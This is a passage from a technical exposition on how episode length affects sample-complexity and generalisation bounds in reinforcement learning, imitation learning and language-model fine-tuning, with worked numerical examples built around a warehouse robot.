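If we count whole episodes, the extra decisions within each one don't increase the sample size. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, the gap is then at most √(Λ/(2m)) times the range of the return, which is the total reward over an episode.

Let each reward lie between 0 and 1. The total return then lies between 0 and T, and the average reward between 0 and 1. The discounted return multiplies the reward at step t by γ^(t−1), for some γ below 1, so its largest value is

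1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1) = (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

This never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), which many papers call the effective horizon. For γ = 0.99 it is 100.

| Return | Range, log A | Bound on the gap, log A | Range, log B | Bound on the gap, log B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 11.5 | 1,000 | 364 |
| Average | 1 | 0.115 | 1 | 0.364 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 63.4 | 7.3 | 100 | 36.4 |

Within each log, the bound is the same fraction of the range for all three returns. Dividing every reward by T removes T from the formula without making the problem easier. To know the total return to within 5 units, we have to know the average reward to within 0.05 in log A and 0.005 in log B. The number of episodes we need grows as the inverse square of the error we allow, so if episodes are ten times as long, we need a hundred times as many.

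In some tasks the total reward stays small without any rescaling. If the robot earns 1 for a completed delivery and nothing otherwise, the return lies between 0 and 1 for any T. Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the assumption that the total is at most 1 from the stricter one that each reward is at most 1/T. A method that relies on the stricter assumption can handle the delivery reward only if we first divide it by T. An error of ε in the original return then becomes ε/T, so a requirement of 1/ε² episodes becomes T²/ε². Two results that both seem independent of the horizon can therefore differ by a factor of T² on the same task.

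### A certificate for the discounted return

Zitouni and colleagues certify a policy drawn at random from a distribution ρ, which the learner may choose after seeing the data. Let V be the policy's expected discounted return in a new episode and V̂ the estimate from m recorded episodes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every ρ satisfies

V ≥ V̂ − R_max × √(τ_min × (1 − γ^(2T)) / (m(1 − γ²)) × (KL(ρ‖μ) + ln(√2/δ))).

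R_max is the largest possible single reward, and μ is a distribution over policies chosen without using these data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖μ), the average of ln(ρ/μ) under ρ, measures how far the learner has moved from μ. It equals ln|H| if μ gives equal weight to |H| policies and ρ selects one of them.

The fraction under the square root comes from asking how much each reward can matter. Changing the reward at step t of one episode alters the average return by at most γ^(t−1)R_max/m. Paulin's inequality uses the sum of the squares of these limits over all mT rewards, which is

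R_max² × (1 + γ² + … + γ^(2T−2))/m = R_max² × (1 − γ^(2T))/(m(1 − γ²)).

The inequality then multiplies this by τ_min to allow for dependence.

Longer episodes do not shrink the margin. For γ = 0.99, the factor (1 − γ^(2T))/(1 − γ²) is 43.5 at T = 100 and 50.3 at T = 1,000, so the margin grows by about 7 per cent and then stays the same. The extra decisions come late in the episode, where they have almost no weight in the return. Only more episodes, faster mixing or a smaller KL term can tighten the certificate.

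The bound still depends much less strongly on γ than earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for reinforcement learning. Those bounds first limited the error in the equation linking the values of successive states, then converted it into an error in the return. According to Zitouni and colleagues, this made the number of episodes needed grow as 1/(1 − γ)⁴, compared with 1/(1 − γ) in their theorem. At γ = 0.99, these two factors differ by a factor of a million.

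### Importance weights

The recorded episodes may come from a different policy than the one we want to certify. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each episode's return by a weight, the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. The weight is a product of one such ratio for each decision in the episode. If the new policy is 1 per cent more likely than the old one to take the recorded action at each of 500 steps, the weight is 1.01^500, or about 145.

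Zitouni and colleagues assume that the weighted rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and they suggest clipping large weights to ensure this. Since rewards are never negative, clipping can only lower the expected weighted return, which makes the certificate more conservative.

However, this assumption does not justify the formula. If only the last action of an episode in log A changes to one that the new policy never takes, the weight falls to zero and removes the whole return, a change of up to 63 R_max. The proof allows a change of only γ^99 × R_max, or 0.37 R_max, at that step. With importance weights, it is safer to clip the weighted return of each episode and treat it as one example.

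The experiments used weights normalised to lie between 0 and 1, which the argument about clipping does not cover either. If 100 episodes each have a weight of 0.001, normalising the weights to add up to 1 raises each to 0.01. The theorem is better justified when the recorded episodes come from the policy we want to certify, because no weights are then needed.

### Results on four simulated robots

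Zitouni and colleagues built the certificate into a training method based on soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control. They tested it on HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, four walking robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1. The certified return rose as the policies improved, and on HalfCheetah it became informative within 100,000 steps. The margin widened when performance fluctuated. Their method performed about as well as soft actor-critic on all four tasks and eventually did better on a version of Ant with long-delayed rewards.

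The method computed a new certificate every 20,000 steps during a run of a million steps, producing 50 certificates, each with a 10 per cent chance of failure. For all 50 to hold at once with probability 0.9, each would need δ = 0.002, which adds 3.9 to the KL term.

The theorem also shows how large the margins must be. With 100 rollouts of 500 steps and a KL term of zero, the margin is 2.3 R_max when τ_min = 4 (its value for independent data) and 36 R_max when τ_min = 1,000. The discounted return can't exceed 99 R_max. A KL term of 10 would raise the larger margin to 80 R_max. The method also set aside some of the rollouts to choose ρ, which widens the margins further.

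### Mixing or whole episodes

If the rollouts are independent, we can ignore the mixing time and treat each discounted return as one example. Apart from small differences in the logarithms, the bound of Zitouni and colleagues is tighter than the finite-class bound for whole episodes only if

τ_min < ½ × (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) × (1 − γ^T)/(1 + γ^T).

At γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 46 for T = 100, 98 for T = 500 and just under 100 for very long episodes. The factor of ½ arises because the PAC-Bayes proof bounds the average squared gap, which makes its margin √2 times as wide as the one obtained by applying Paulin's inequality directly. If we applied the same proof to whole episodes, their margin would widen by the same factor, and the thresholds would double to 92, 196 and 199.

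The running example has a τ_min of 62, which lies between the thresholds for the two logs. The table shows the margins for rewards between 0 and 1, with a KL term of 50 and no importance weights.

| Method | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole episodes | 7.3 | 36.4 |
| Zitouni and colleagues | 8.5 | 28.8 |
| Paulin's inequality with a union bound | 6.0 | 20.3 |

With the cautious setting of τ_min = 1,000 on HalfCheetah, the margin was about three times as wide as counting whole episodes would have given. Without knowing how fast the process mixes, counting episodes is always better, because the only safe value of τ_min is then 4T and the threshold never exceeds T/2.

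### Compounding errors in imitation

So far the recorded episodes have had the same distribution as the new ones. This changes when a robot learns by imitation and then acts on its own. In behaviour cloning, the simplest method, an expert supplies m episodes and the learner trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. A mistake can take the robot into a situation the expert never encountered, where it has no training data and may keep making mistakes.

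Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this can make the total error grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε at each step while it is still on the expert's path, and one error ruins the rest of the episode. An error at the first step costs T decisions, an error at the second costs T − 1, and so on. The expected cost is therefore at most

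ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

With ε = 0.001, the robot loses about 5 decisions per episode on average when T = 100 and about 370 when T = 1,000. If it could recover immediately from every error, it would lose an average of 0.1 and 1, respectively.

One remedy is to let the learner act and ask the expert to label the situations it reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, a method of this kind, and proved that the number of mistakes then grows only linearly with T. The expert must be available during training.

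### Removing the extra factor of T

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that behaviour cloning can avoid the quadratic growth without further help from the expert. Let R be the largest possible total reward in an episode. The classical analysis bounds the share of wrong decisions on the expert's path by about Λ/m, then multiplies by RT to bound the loss in return. If each decision can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals T and this bound is about T²Λ/m.

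Each step can be tight, but not both for the same policy. The share of wrong decisions can reach Λ/m only if the mistakes are concentrated in a few rare episodes, whereas multiplying by T is necessary only if they are spread thinly over many episodes. In that case, they would have shown up in the m recorded episodes.

For a deterministic expert and deterministic candidate policies, a short argument avoids the waste. Let q be the probability that a candidate disagrees with the expert at least once during an expert episode. The candidate matches all m recorded episodes with probability (1 − q)^m, which is at most e^(−mq). By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that matches the whole log has

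q ≤ Λ/m.

If the candidate takes control, it follows the expert's path until they first disagree. The probability of any disagreement is therefore still q, and disagreeing can lower an episode's return by at most R, so the loss in return is at most RΛ/m. This is 0.027R for log A and 0.27R for log B. The classical bound gives 2.7R and 265R, both useless because the loss cannot exceed R.

Foster and colleagues prove a version that also allows candidates to choose actions at random. The learner minimises the log loss on the expert's actions, which is the same as maximum likelihood. The Hellinger bound from the analysis of whole episodes then applies, and the loss in return is at most

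8R × ln(2|H|/δ)/m.

The larger constant makes this 0.21R for log A and uninformative for log B.

The result has three conditions:

- The expert is deterministic and belongs to the policy class.
- The total reward lies between 0 and R. If R grows with T, so does the bound, though only linearly.
- The complexity of the class does not grow with T, as when the learner uses one rule at every step.

If the learner has a separate rule for each step, ln|H| is T times as large, so the bound regains its factor of T. For a robot with 100 situations and two actions, ln|H| is 69 with one shared rule and 6,900 with a separate rule for each of 100 steps. In that case, labels from the expert during training can help by replacing R with μ, the largest loss that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. For shared rules, Foster and colleagues prove that no method can improve on a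 loss of order T/m in general, even with such labels and μ = 1. Their example has two states, two actions and two candidate policies.

A stochastic expert is harder to imitate than a deterministic one. The main term in the bound becomes √(σ² × ln(|H|/δ)/m), where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the return. σ² can be as large as R², so with R = T the number of episodes needed for a fixed accuracy can grow as T². A lower bound shows that this growth is sometimes unavoidable. If no single action changes the expected return by more than a constant, σ² and the number of episodes needed grow only linearly in T.

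The factor RT can also reappear if the expert is outside the policy class. If the best policy in the class disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of decisions, choosing the policy with the fewest wrong actions can still lose RTε, however much data the learner has. A stricter measure of the distance between the class and the expert removes the factor T, but it compares whole episodes, so keeping that distance small may become harder as episodes grow longer.

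In experiments, Foster and colleagues trained imitators with the same network architecture as the expert and scaled the rewards so that the expert's average return was at most 1 at every horizon. The loss in return hardly changed with the horizon on Walker2d, and fell slightly on the Atari game BeamRider. A loss that is constant on this scale would grow in proportion to T on the original scale. In a third task, the imitator had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, and its loss rose with the horizon. The experts for longer sequences had larger network weights, which suggests that the task required a more complex policy as T grew.

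### Errors in the distribution of whole sequences

Language models generate text one token at a time, so errors can also build up over a sequence. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution P of whole sequences and the model's distribution Q. By the chain rule,

KL(P‖Q) = sum over t of the expected divergence at step t, given the earlier tokens.

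The earlier tokens come from the true process. Minimising this divergence is the same as minimising the expected log loss of next-token prediction, so the measure of error matches the training objective.

Let H₀ be the set of rules for a single step, and suppose the true probability of a token is never more than e^G times the probability that a candidate gives it. If the model uses one rule at every step, then for any ε > 0, up to constants,

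KL(P‖Q) ≲ (1 + ε) × (smallest divergence in the class) + ((1 + ε)²/ε) × (TG + 1) × ln(|H₀|/δ)/m.

The first term is the approximation error, which more data cannot remove. Its factor, 1 + ε, does not depend on T. When researchers measured error by the squared Hellinger distance, computationally efficient methods could multiply the approximation error by a factor that grows with T. But the smallest divergence usually grows with the length of the sequence. If the best rule loses 0.01 nats per token, it loses 1 nat over 100 tokens and 10 over 1,000. Xu and colleagues also prove that a factor of exactly 1 is impossible in general without an extra error of order T/√m.

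The second term is the estimation error, which comes from having limited data and grows linearly with T. Xu and colleagues prove that this linear growth is unavoidable for some classes with a separate rule at each step. They extend the result to a single shared rule when the true process uses different rules at different steps. The extension covers the total error, including the part that arises because no shared rule fits, so it does not show that the estimation error alone must grow.

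For some shared rules, the expected divergence for a whole episode does not grow with the horizon T. In the earlier example of a robot that stays in its room with probability θ, every step gives information about θ, and the divergence is about 1/(2m) for any T, or 0.00025 nats in log A. If each step had its own staying probability, the divergence would be about T/(2m), which is 0.025 nats in log A and 2.5 in log B.

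A small divergence also limits the loss in return. If the total reward lies between 0 and R, Pinsker's inequality implies that the expected returns of two sequence distributions differ by at most R√(KL/2). Since the general bound on the divergence grows with T, this limit is of order R√(T/m), whereas the bound of Foster and colleagues for a deterministic expert is of order R/m. The newer result has the advantage of controlling its approximation error when the true process is outside the class.

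### Learning to act in a number of episodes that does not depend on T

A reinforcement learner has no expert to copy and must find rewards for itself. The random exploration method described by Chaudhry and Ren needed a number of episodes exponential in T. A learner can do much better if there are few states and the environment follows the same rules at every step, because the learner then observes the same transitions many times in a long episode.

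Li and colleagues proved that the number of episodes need not depend on T at all. With S states, A actions and a total reward of at most 1 per episode, their method finds a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

(SA)^(O(S)) × ln(1/δ)/ε⁵

episodes. Here O(S) stands for some constant times S.

The best action can depend on how much time is left. Suppose the robot earns 1/T for each step it waits and 1 for leaving, which it can do only once. It should wait until the last step and then leave, which earns almost 2, whereas a rule that ignores the step earns only 1. There are A^(ST) deterministic policies that can depend on the step, so a union bound over all of them would depend on T again, since ln|H| = ST × ln A. Earlier work had reduced the dependence to powers of ln T by considering only policies that are optimal in at least one of a finite grid of possible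 environments. Li and colleagues removed the logarithms by relating the problem to discounted ones, where a single rule for all steps is optimal and there are only A^S such rules.

However, this bound grows very quickly with the number of states. With 10 states, two actions and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 10¹⁸ episodes, even if the constant in the exponent is 1. An earlier bound cited by Li and colleagues is about SA/ε² + S²A/ε, or 4,000 episodes, times a power of ln T. At T = 1,000, even the cube of ln T is only about 330, so the bound with logarithms is far better in practice. In both results, the number of decisions still grows with T, because every episode contains T of them.

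If the learner can restart from any state, the method of Li and colleagues needs on the order of S⁶A⁴ × ln(1/δ)/ε³ batches of T decisions. This number avoids the exponential dependence on S but is still about 10¹⁰ in the same example.

### An effective horizon for planning

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, use the term "effective horizon" for something unrelated to discounting. Their quantity measures how far ahead a simple learner must search to find the best next action. The learner tries every sequence of the next k actions, follows each with random actions until the end of the episode, and repeats this j times. It keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average return, then moves on to the next step. With A actions, this takes

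T² × A^k × j = T² × A^(k + log_A j)

decisions in total. The effective horizon D is the smallest value of k + log_A j for which the learner finds an optimal policy at least half the time.

If only one sequence of T actions earns a reward, D is about T and the search is infeasible for long episodes. If every correct action earns a reward, D grows only as the logarithm of T. It stays small even if the learner receives all those rewards at the end, because the learner can still tell from random continuations which first action is better. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, D is at most 10.2. The formula gives about 180 million decisions, compared with about 10²⁵ in the worst case for that horizon.

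Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure on 155 deterministic environments, including Atari games and grid worlds, with horizons of 10 to 200. They compared it with the number of decisions that two widely used algorithms, PPO and DQN, needed to find an optimal policy. PPO improves a policy in small steps, and DQN learns the value of each action. The table gives rank correlations across the environments each algorithm solved (95 for PPO and 117 for DQN).

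| Predictor | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound with the full horizon | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Bound that ignores rewards beyond a planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Bound with the effective horizon D | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Results of the other algorithm | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The bound based on D predicted the difficulties of each algorithm, PPO and DQN, about as well as the other's results did. It was typically wrong by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN. It predicted the effect of reward changes on training less well, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.35. Computing D also requires a complete table of the environment, which is rarely available for a new task.

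In deterministic environments, a learner can memorise a sequence of actions, so these results are weak evidence about generalisation. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, made the same environments random by repeating the previous action with probability 25 per cent. They replaced the table of returns with a neural network that estimates the value of each action. The number of decisions this learner needed correlated at 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's. These correlations compare algorithms and do not test the formula for D directly. The researchers also tuned the new learner's search depth and number of episodes for each environment. It solved 69 environments, while PPO solved 96 and DQN solved 76.

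### Which quantity can replace T

A discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 whether the robot's situation changes every step or once an hour. A planning depth of 10 for Freeway does not mean that frames ten steps apart are independent. The effective horizon and the planning depth can each replace T only in certain bounds.

| Quantity | Meaning | Where it can replace T | Conditions |
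|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 − γ) | Largest discounted return if each reward is at most 1 | The range of the return when we count whole episodes | The guarantee is for the discounted return |
| 1/(1 − γ²) | Sum of the squared discount weights | The factor T in √(Λτ_minT/(2m)) | The guarantee is for the discounted return, we have a safe value of τ_min, and there are no importance weights |
| R | Largest total reward in an episode | The range of the return, and the factor T² in the classical imitation bound T²Λ/m | For imitation, the expert is deterministic and in the class, and the complexity of the class does not grow with T |
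| μ | Largest cost of one wrong action if the expert then takes over | One of the two factors of T in T²Λ/m | The expert is deterministic and in the class, and labels the situations that the learner reaches |
| D | Planning depth | The exponent in the worst-case search cost A^T | The environment is deterministic and the learner uses the search method that defines D |

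## When the learner changes its own data, and when failures are rare

An effective sample size corrects for repeated information, but not for data from the wrong distribution. When a learner acts on what it has learned, it changes the situations it meets, so its old data can stop being representative as soon as it improves.

### A sampling term and a shift term

Suppose a corridor in the warehouse forks. The policy that recorded log A turned right in 2 per cent of deliveries, and the updated policy turns right in 90 per cent. A rule for spotting obstacles is wrong on 2 per cent of decisions in deliveries that go left and on 30 per cent in those that go right. The rule's expected error rises from 2.6 to 27 per cent under the updated policy, although neither the rule nor the warehouse has changed.

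Write L_old(h) for the expected loss of rule h in episodes of the old policy and L_new(h) for its expected loss under the new one. Then

L_new(h) − L̂(h) = [L_new(h) − L_old(h)] + [L_old(h) − L̂(h)].

The difference L_old − L̂ is the sampling term, which shrinks as the log grows. The shift term, L_new − L_old, does not involve the training sample, so recording more episodes with the old policy leaves it unchanged. At the fork, the shift term is about 25 percentage points.

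For losses between 0 and 1, the shift term is at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of episodes. Small changes in a policy can make this distance large. If the two policies' action probabilities differ by at most 0.01 in total variation in every situation, we can run both with shared random numbers so that they choose the same action at each step with probability at least 0.99. The probability that they ever choose different actions is then at most 63 per cent over 100 decisions, but it can be almost 100 per cent over 1,000. This guarantees only that the shift term is at most 0.63 in log A and nearly 1 in log B. The true shift is much smaller if the robot soon returns to its usual route.

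The simplest remedy is to record new episodes with the new policy, but the episode count then restarts from zero. If the learner had updated its policy after every 20 episodes, the 2,000 episodes of log A would come from 100 different policies.

### Importance weights and their effective sample size

Log A still contains about 40 deliveries that went right, and importance weighting makes them count for more. It multiplies each episode's loss by w, the episode's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The average of these weighted losses has expected value L_new(h), provided that the old policy could have produced every episode the new one can. At the fork, w is 0.90/0.02 = 45 for deliveries that went right and about 0.10 for those that went left.

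If we treat the weights as fixed and the losses as independent with variance σ², the weighted average Σwℓ/Σw has variance σ² × Σw²/(Σw)². It is as precise as an ordinary average of

(Σw)² / Σw²

episodes. This is the effective sample size of the weights, which Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, trace to work by Kong in 1992. For the fork it is about 49, so nearly all the evidence about the new policy comes from the 40 deliveries that went right.

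The weights have mean 1 under the old policy, so in a large log the effective size approaches m/E[w²]. The mean squared weight E[w²] equals 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-square divergence between the two distributions. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an upper limit of m/e^KL on the effective size, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old. At a KL divergence of 3 nats, the effective size is at most a twentieth of the number of episodes, or 100 for the 2,000 episodes in log A.

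The variance-based count for correlated data did not fit a bound for a whole class, but this one does if we know E[w²]. The weighted loss X of an episode is never negative, and e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for every x ≥ 0. In the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, this limits the chance that the weighted average falls below its mean by ε to e^(−mε²/(2E[X²])), however large the biggest weight is. Since losses are at most 1, E[X²] is at most E[w²]. With the union bound and Λ = ln|H| + ln(1/δ), every h in H satisfies

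L_new(h) ≤ weighted training loss + √(2Λ × E[w²]/m).

This margin is twice the one for m/E[w²] independent episodes of the new policy. At the fork it is 0.35 for a single rule and an uninformative 1.5 for the whole class. The inequality only limits how far the weighted loss can fall below the true loss. Very large weights can still make the weighted loss far too high, so the guarantee may hold but be too loose to be useful.

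### The collapse with the horizon

The weight w of an episode is the product of one ratio per decision. If the squared ratio averages 1.01 at every decision, regardless of what came before, then E[w²] = 1.01^T for an episode of T decisions. For T = 100 this is about 2.7, so the 2,000 episodes of log A have an effective sample size of about 740. If the average is 1.10 instead, E[w²] is about 13,800 and the effective sample size is less than one.

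| Average squared ratio | Change to an even choice between two actions | Effective episodes, log A | Effective episodes, log B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 51.6 to 48.4 | 1,810 | 74 |
| 1.01 | 55 to 45 | 740 | 0.01 |
| 1.10 | 66 to 34 | 0.15 | about 10^(−39) |

These figures use the true mean squared weight. The formula (Σw)²/Σw², computed from a log, is always at least 1 and can be large even when the true figure is tiny. For example, suppose the old policy turned right in one delivery in 10,000 and the new policy turns right in half of them. With probability 82 per cent, log A contains no right turn. Every weight is then 0.5, and the computed effective size is the full 2,000, while m/E[w²] is 0.8. The average weight can be used to detect the problem here, because it is 0.5 when it should be close to 1.

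*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) studies language models that train on answers from slightly outdated versions of themselves. It describes the same problem under its established name, the "curse of the horizon". Small differences in token probabilities between the two versions multiply along an answer until a few answers dominate each update. Clipping the importance weights reduces the variance but introduces bias.

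Fakoor and colleagues avoid the product by weighting each token only by its own ratio. In the 55-to-45 case, the effective share of the tokens is 1/1.01, or 99 per cent, for answers of any length. The share can be this high even when the old answers represent the new model poorly, because each ratio corrects the choice of one token but not the choice of the earlier tokens. Fakoor and colleagues note that this biases the training signal. They use the effective share to control training, not as a guarantee. When it falls, their method lowers the maximum weight of a token and strengthens a penalty for moving away from the policy that generated the data.

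Even fresh data can come from a slightly different policy. In one of their experiments, an eight-billion-parameter model generated its answers at lower numerical precision than it used in training. By the thirtieth iteration, the model trained with GRPO, a common method that clips the ratios to a fixed range, did worse on all five tests than it had before training. The adaptive method kept the model above its starting level.

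### Deep Q-learning on replayed data

Deep Q-learning combines dependent data with a changing policy. The learner stores its recent decisions in a buffer and trains on batches drawn from it, a technique called replay. Halgryn and colleagues prove that replay does not increase dependence if the sampler keeps decisions in their original order and takes none twice, because two decisions k places apart in the batch were then at least k steps apart in the log. This guarantee does not cover the usual sampler, which can draw the same decision repeatedly. In their experiments with the Wasserstein proxy, replay weakened dependence without removing it. Replay adds no evidence, since the batches contain only decisions already in the buffer.

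Their main theorem bounds the error in the learned values after many updates. Let s be the smoothness of the function to be learned, roughly the number of derivatives it has, and d its dimension. For functions composed of several simpler ones, s and d refer to the hardest component. Leaving out logarithms, the errors are of order

- n^(−s/(2s + d)) for independent data, from earlier work by Fan and colleagues;
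- n^(−s/(2s + 2d)) for the dependent data.

With s = 2 and d = 4, halving the error takes 16 times as much data at the independent rate and 64 times at the dependent rate.

Halgryn and colleagues attribute the slower rate to a smaller effective sample size, but the change in the exponent comes from another step in their proof. Their effective sample size is of order n/log n, and substituting that for n in the independent rate would add only a logarithmic factor. Let C, which plays the role of ln|H|, be the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate every network in the class. The squared error due to limited data is of order C/n with independent data and of order C²/n in their proof, ignoring logarithmic factors.

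The square comes from the concentration inequality they use. In suitable units, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a deviation t by about e^(−t²), so a union bound over e^C functions needs t to be about √C. Their inequality gives only e^(−t), so t must be about C. A larger network also approximates the target better, with a squared error of order C^(−2s/d). Setting this equal to C/n gives a total squared error of n^(−2s/(2s + d)), and using C²/n instead gives n^(−2s/(2s + 2d)). The square roots of these are the two rates in the list.

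The theorem has no lower bound showing that the loss is necessary, and other results suggest that it often isn't. Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, study networks trained by gradient descent on data whose β-mixing coefficients fall exponentially. The networks' squared error is of order n^(−2s/(2s + d) + ε) for any ε > 0, which is almost the rate for independent data. Kengne and Wade (2026), in *Deep regression learning from dependent observations with minimum error entropy principle*, assume strong mixing, a weaker condition than β-mixing. For Gaussian noise of known distribution, they match the best possible rate up to a logarithmic factor. *Statistical Properties of Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Data* (2024) also reaches the rate for independent data up to a logarithmic factor under exponential β-mixing, but its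 rates are slower under polynomial mixing.

The doubled dimension therefore looks like an artefact of the proof when the log is β-mixing. It is still unknown whether the same is true for the wider range of processes that Halgryn and colleagues allow, because their coefficient can fall quickly even when β does not.

Their assumptions about the policy matter more in practice. They assume stationarity, so a single fixed policy must have filled the whole buffer, whereas a real learner changes its policy as it collects data. They also assume coverage. A finite constant φ has to limit the mismatch between the data and the situations that the learner's successive policies would reach. The error in the final values is at most

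2φ/(1 − γ)² × the largest error in any one update,

plus a term that vanishes as the number of updates grows. At γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 20,000φ. If the old policy never turned right at the fork and a later one does, φ is infinite and the bound fails for any n. Halgryn and colleagues name drift in the policy as a problem for future work.

### Reward models and new answers

In learning from human feedback, a policy can also move away from the data that trained its grader. The term for grader error in the bound of Tang and colleagues is a shift term of this kind. Let e be the reward model's error on an answer and w the answer's importance weight relative to the data on which people gave their preferences. The average error on the new answers is E[w × e] over the old ones, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most

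√E[w²] × √E[e²].

The factor √E[w²] is the √(1 + χ²) in their bound, so it grows with the horizon as before. For answers of 100 tokens, an average squared ratio of 1.01 per token multiplies the grader's error by 1.6. At 1.10 the multiplier is 117, so a root-mean-square error of 0.1 gives a limit of 11.7, which is no use for rewards between 0 and 1. These multipliers apply to the worst case, in which the grader's errors are concentrated on the answers that the new policy favours. Training can push towards that case, because it rewards the policy for finding answers that the grader overrates.

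Tang and colleagues split the multiplier into a factor for changed prompts and a factor for changed answers. If the factors are 1.5 and 2, the grader's error grows at most threefold. Collecting preferences on answers from the current policy reduces the second factor. The grader's error is hard to measure because people usually say only which of two answers they prefer, not how good each is.

Their bound contains another term that more prompts cannot remove, which comes from clipping. Training usually penalises a policy for moving away from a reference model, using the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two assign to each answer. Clipping extreme log ratios makes their average less noisy but changes what it measures. With 500 prompts, 16 attempts at each and δ = 0.05, the bound is tightest when the threshold clips about 17 per cent of the log ratios. With more data, the best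 threshold clips fewer. The theorem requires a threshold fixed in advance, so Tang and colleagues call choosing it from the same sample a heuristic.

### Changes of regime

The environment can change the mix of situations even if the policy stays the same. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, models an environment that switches between a calm regime and a crisis. Let π be the share of crisis data in training, p the probability that the next observation comes from a crisis, and R₀ and R₁ a rule's expected losses in the two regimes. The shift term is then exactly

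(p − π) × (R₁ − R₀).

The same formula gives (0.90 − 0.02) × (0.30 − 0.02) = 0.246 for the fork. The shift disappears if training contains the right share of crises or if the rule does equally well in both regimes.

Poudel also uses blocking to derive a formula for the effective count in the sampling term. Suppose a dry floor becomes wet with probability 0.001 at each decision and a wet one dries with probability 0.009. By that formula, 200,000 decisions count as about 120. Recording ten times as many decisions would raise this count but not change the shift term.

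If the training data contains no crises, part of the error can remain however large n is. Suppose the correct action on a wet floor is either always to brake or never to brake, and the learner can't tell which from a log recorded on a dry floor. In at least one of these two cases, any learner will be wrong on a wet floor at least half the time. If the next floor is wet with probability p = 0.05, the learner's excess error in that case is at least 0.025, however many dry-floor decisions it has trained on. Poudel states a theorem of this kind, with a lower bound of p times a distance between the regimes. That bound is too high when the distance is near its maximum of 1, because a learner that guesses at random has an excess error of only p/2.

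Poudel tested the penalty on 25 years of data from ten stock indices. Five types of model were trained on eight years of data to predict whether an index would rise the next day, then tested on the following two years. When Poudel computed the penalty from the actual share of crisis days in the test period, its rank correlation with the size of the shift was 0.73. Much of this correlation is built in, because both quantities contain the difference between the crisis shares in training and testing. When Poudel estimated the test-period share from the training years alone, the correlation was 0.08 and not distinguishable from zero. A classifier could easily tell crisis days from calm ones, but Poudel could not predict from the training data how many crises would come next.

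### Repeated looks at the same episodes

Selection can weaken a guarantee even when the distribution stays the same. If we fix M checkpoints of a model in advance and pick the one that does best on held-out episodes, the union bound adds ln M to the complexity term, as Tang and colleagues note for their bound. Choosing among 100 checkpoints raises the margin from 0.087 to 0.138 with 200 episodes, and from 0.027 to 0.044 with 2,000.

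This calculation fails if earlier scores influence which candidates we try next. Suppose 200 held-out deliveries each succeed or fail by a fair coin flip, so any predictor will be right half the time on new deliveries. We test 100 predictors that guess at random, reverse the guesses of any that are right less than half the time, and combine all 100 by majority vote. Each now has a slight advantage on the held-out deliveries by luck, and the vote adds these advantages together. The vote is right on about 71 per cent of the held-out deliveries, 0.21 above its accuracy on new ones. This gap exceeds the 0.138 that would apply to candidates fixed in advance, even though we scored only 101 predictors, including the vote.

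A team that adjusts its training after each evaluation does something similar without meaning to. Using fresh episodes for every evaluation is safe, but k evaluations then need k times as much data as one. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) shows that, for estimating averages, the sample only has to grow as √k, up to logarithmic factors, so 100 evaluations need about ten times as much data as one. The method uses differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to each answer that no single example has much influence on it. No computationally efficient method can do much better than √k for arbitrary questions of this type.

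*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) applies the idea to a held-out set. Its algorithm compares a candidate's training score with its held-out score. If the two are close, it reports the training score. Otherwise, it reports the held-out score with noise added. The held-out set can therefore be reused for many candidates, as long as few of them overfit.

Selecting prompts by their results causes the same problem. Suppose a model solves each of 500 prompts with probability 10 per cent, and we keep those it solved at least three times in 16 attempts. About 105 prompts remain, with a recorded success rate of 21 per cent, but new attempts at them would succeed only 10 per cent of the time. Even a result from new attempts applies to prompts that would pass the same selection, not to the original population.

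### No failures in k episodes

Suppose a fixed policy completes k independent episodes without a failure. If it fails in a fraction p of episodes, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^k. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3/k.

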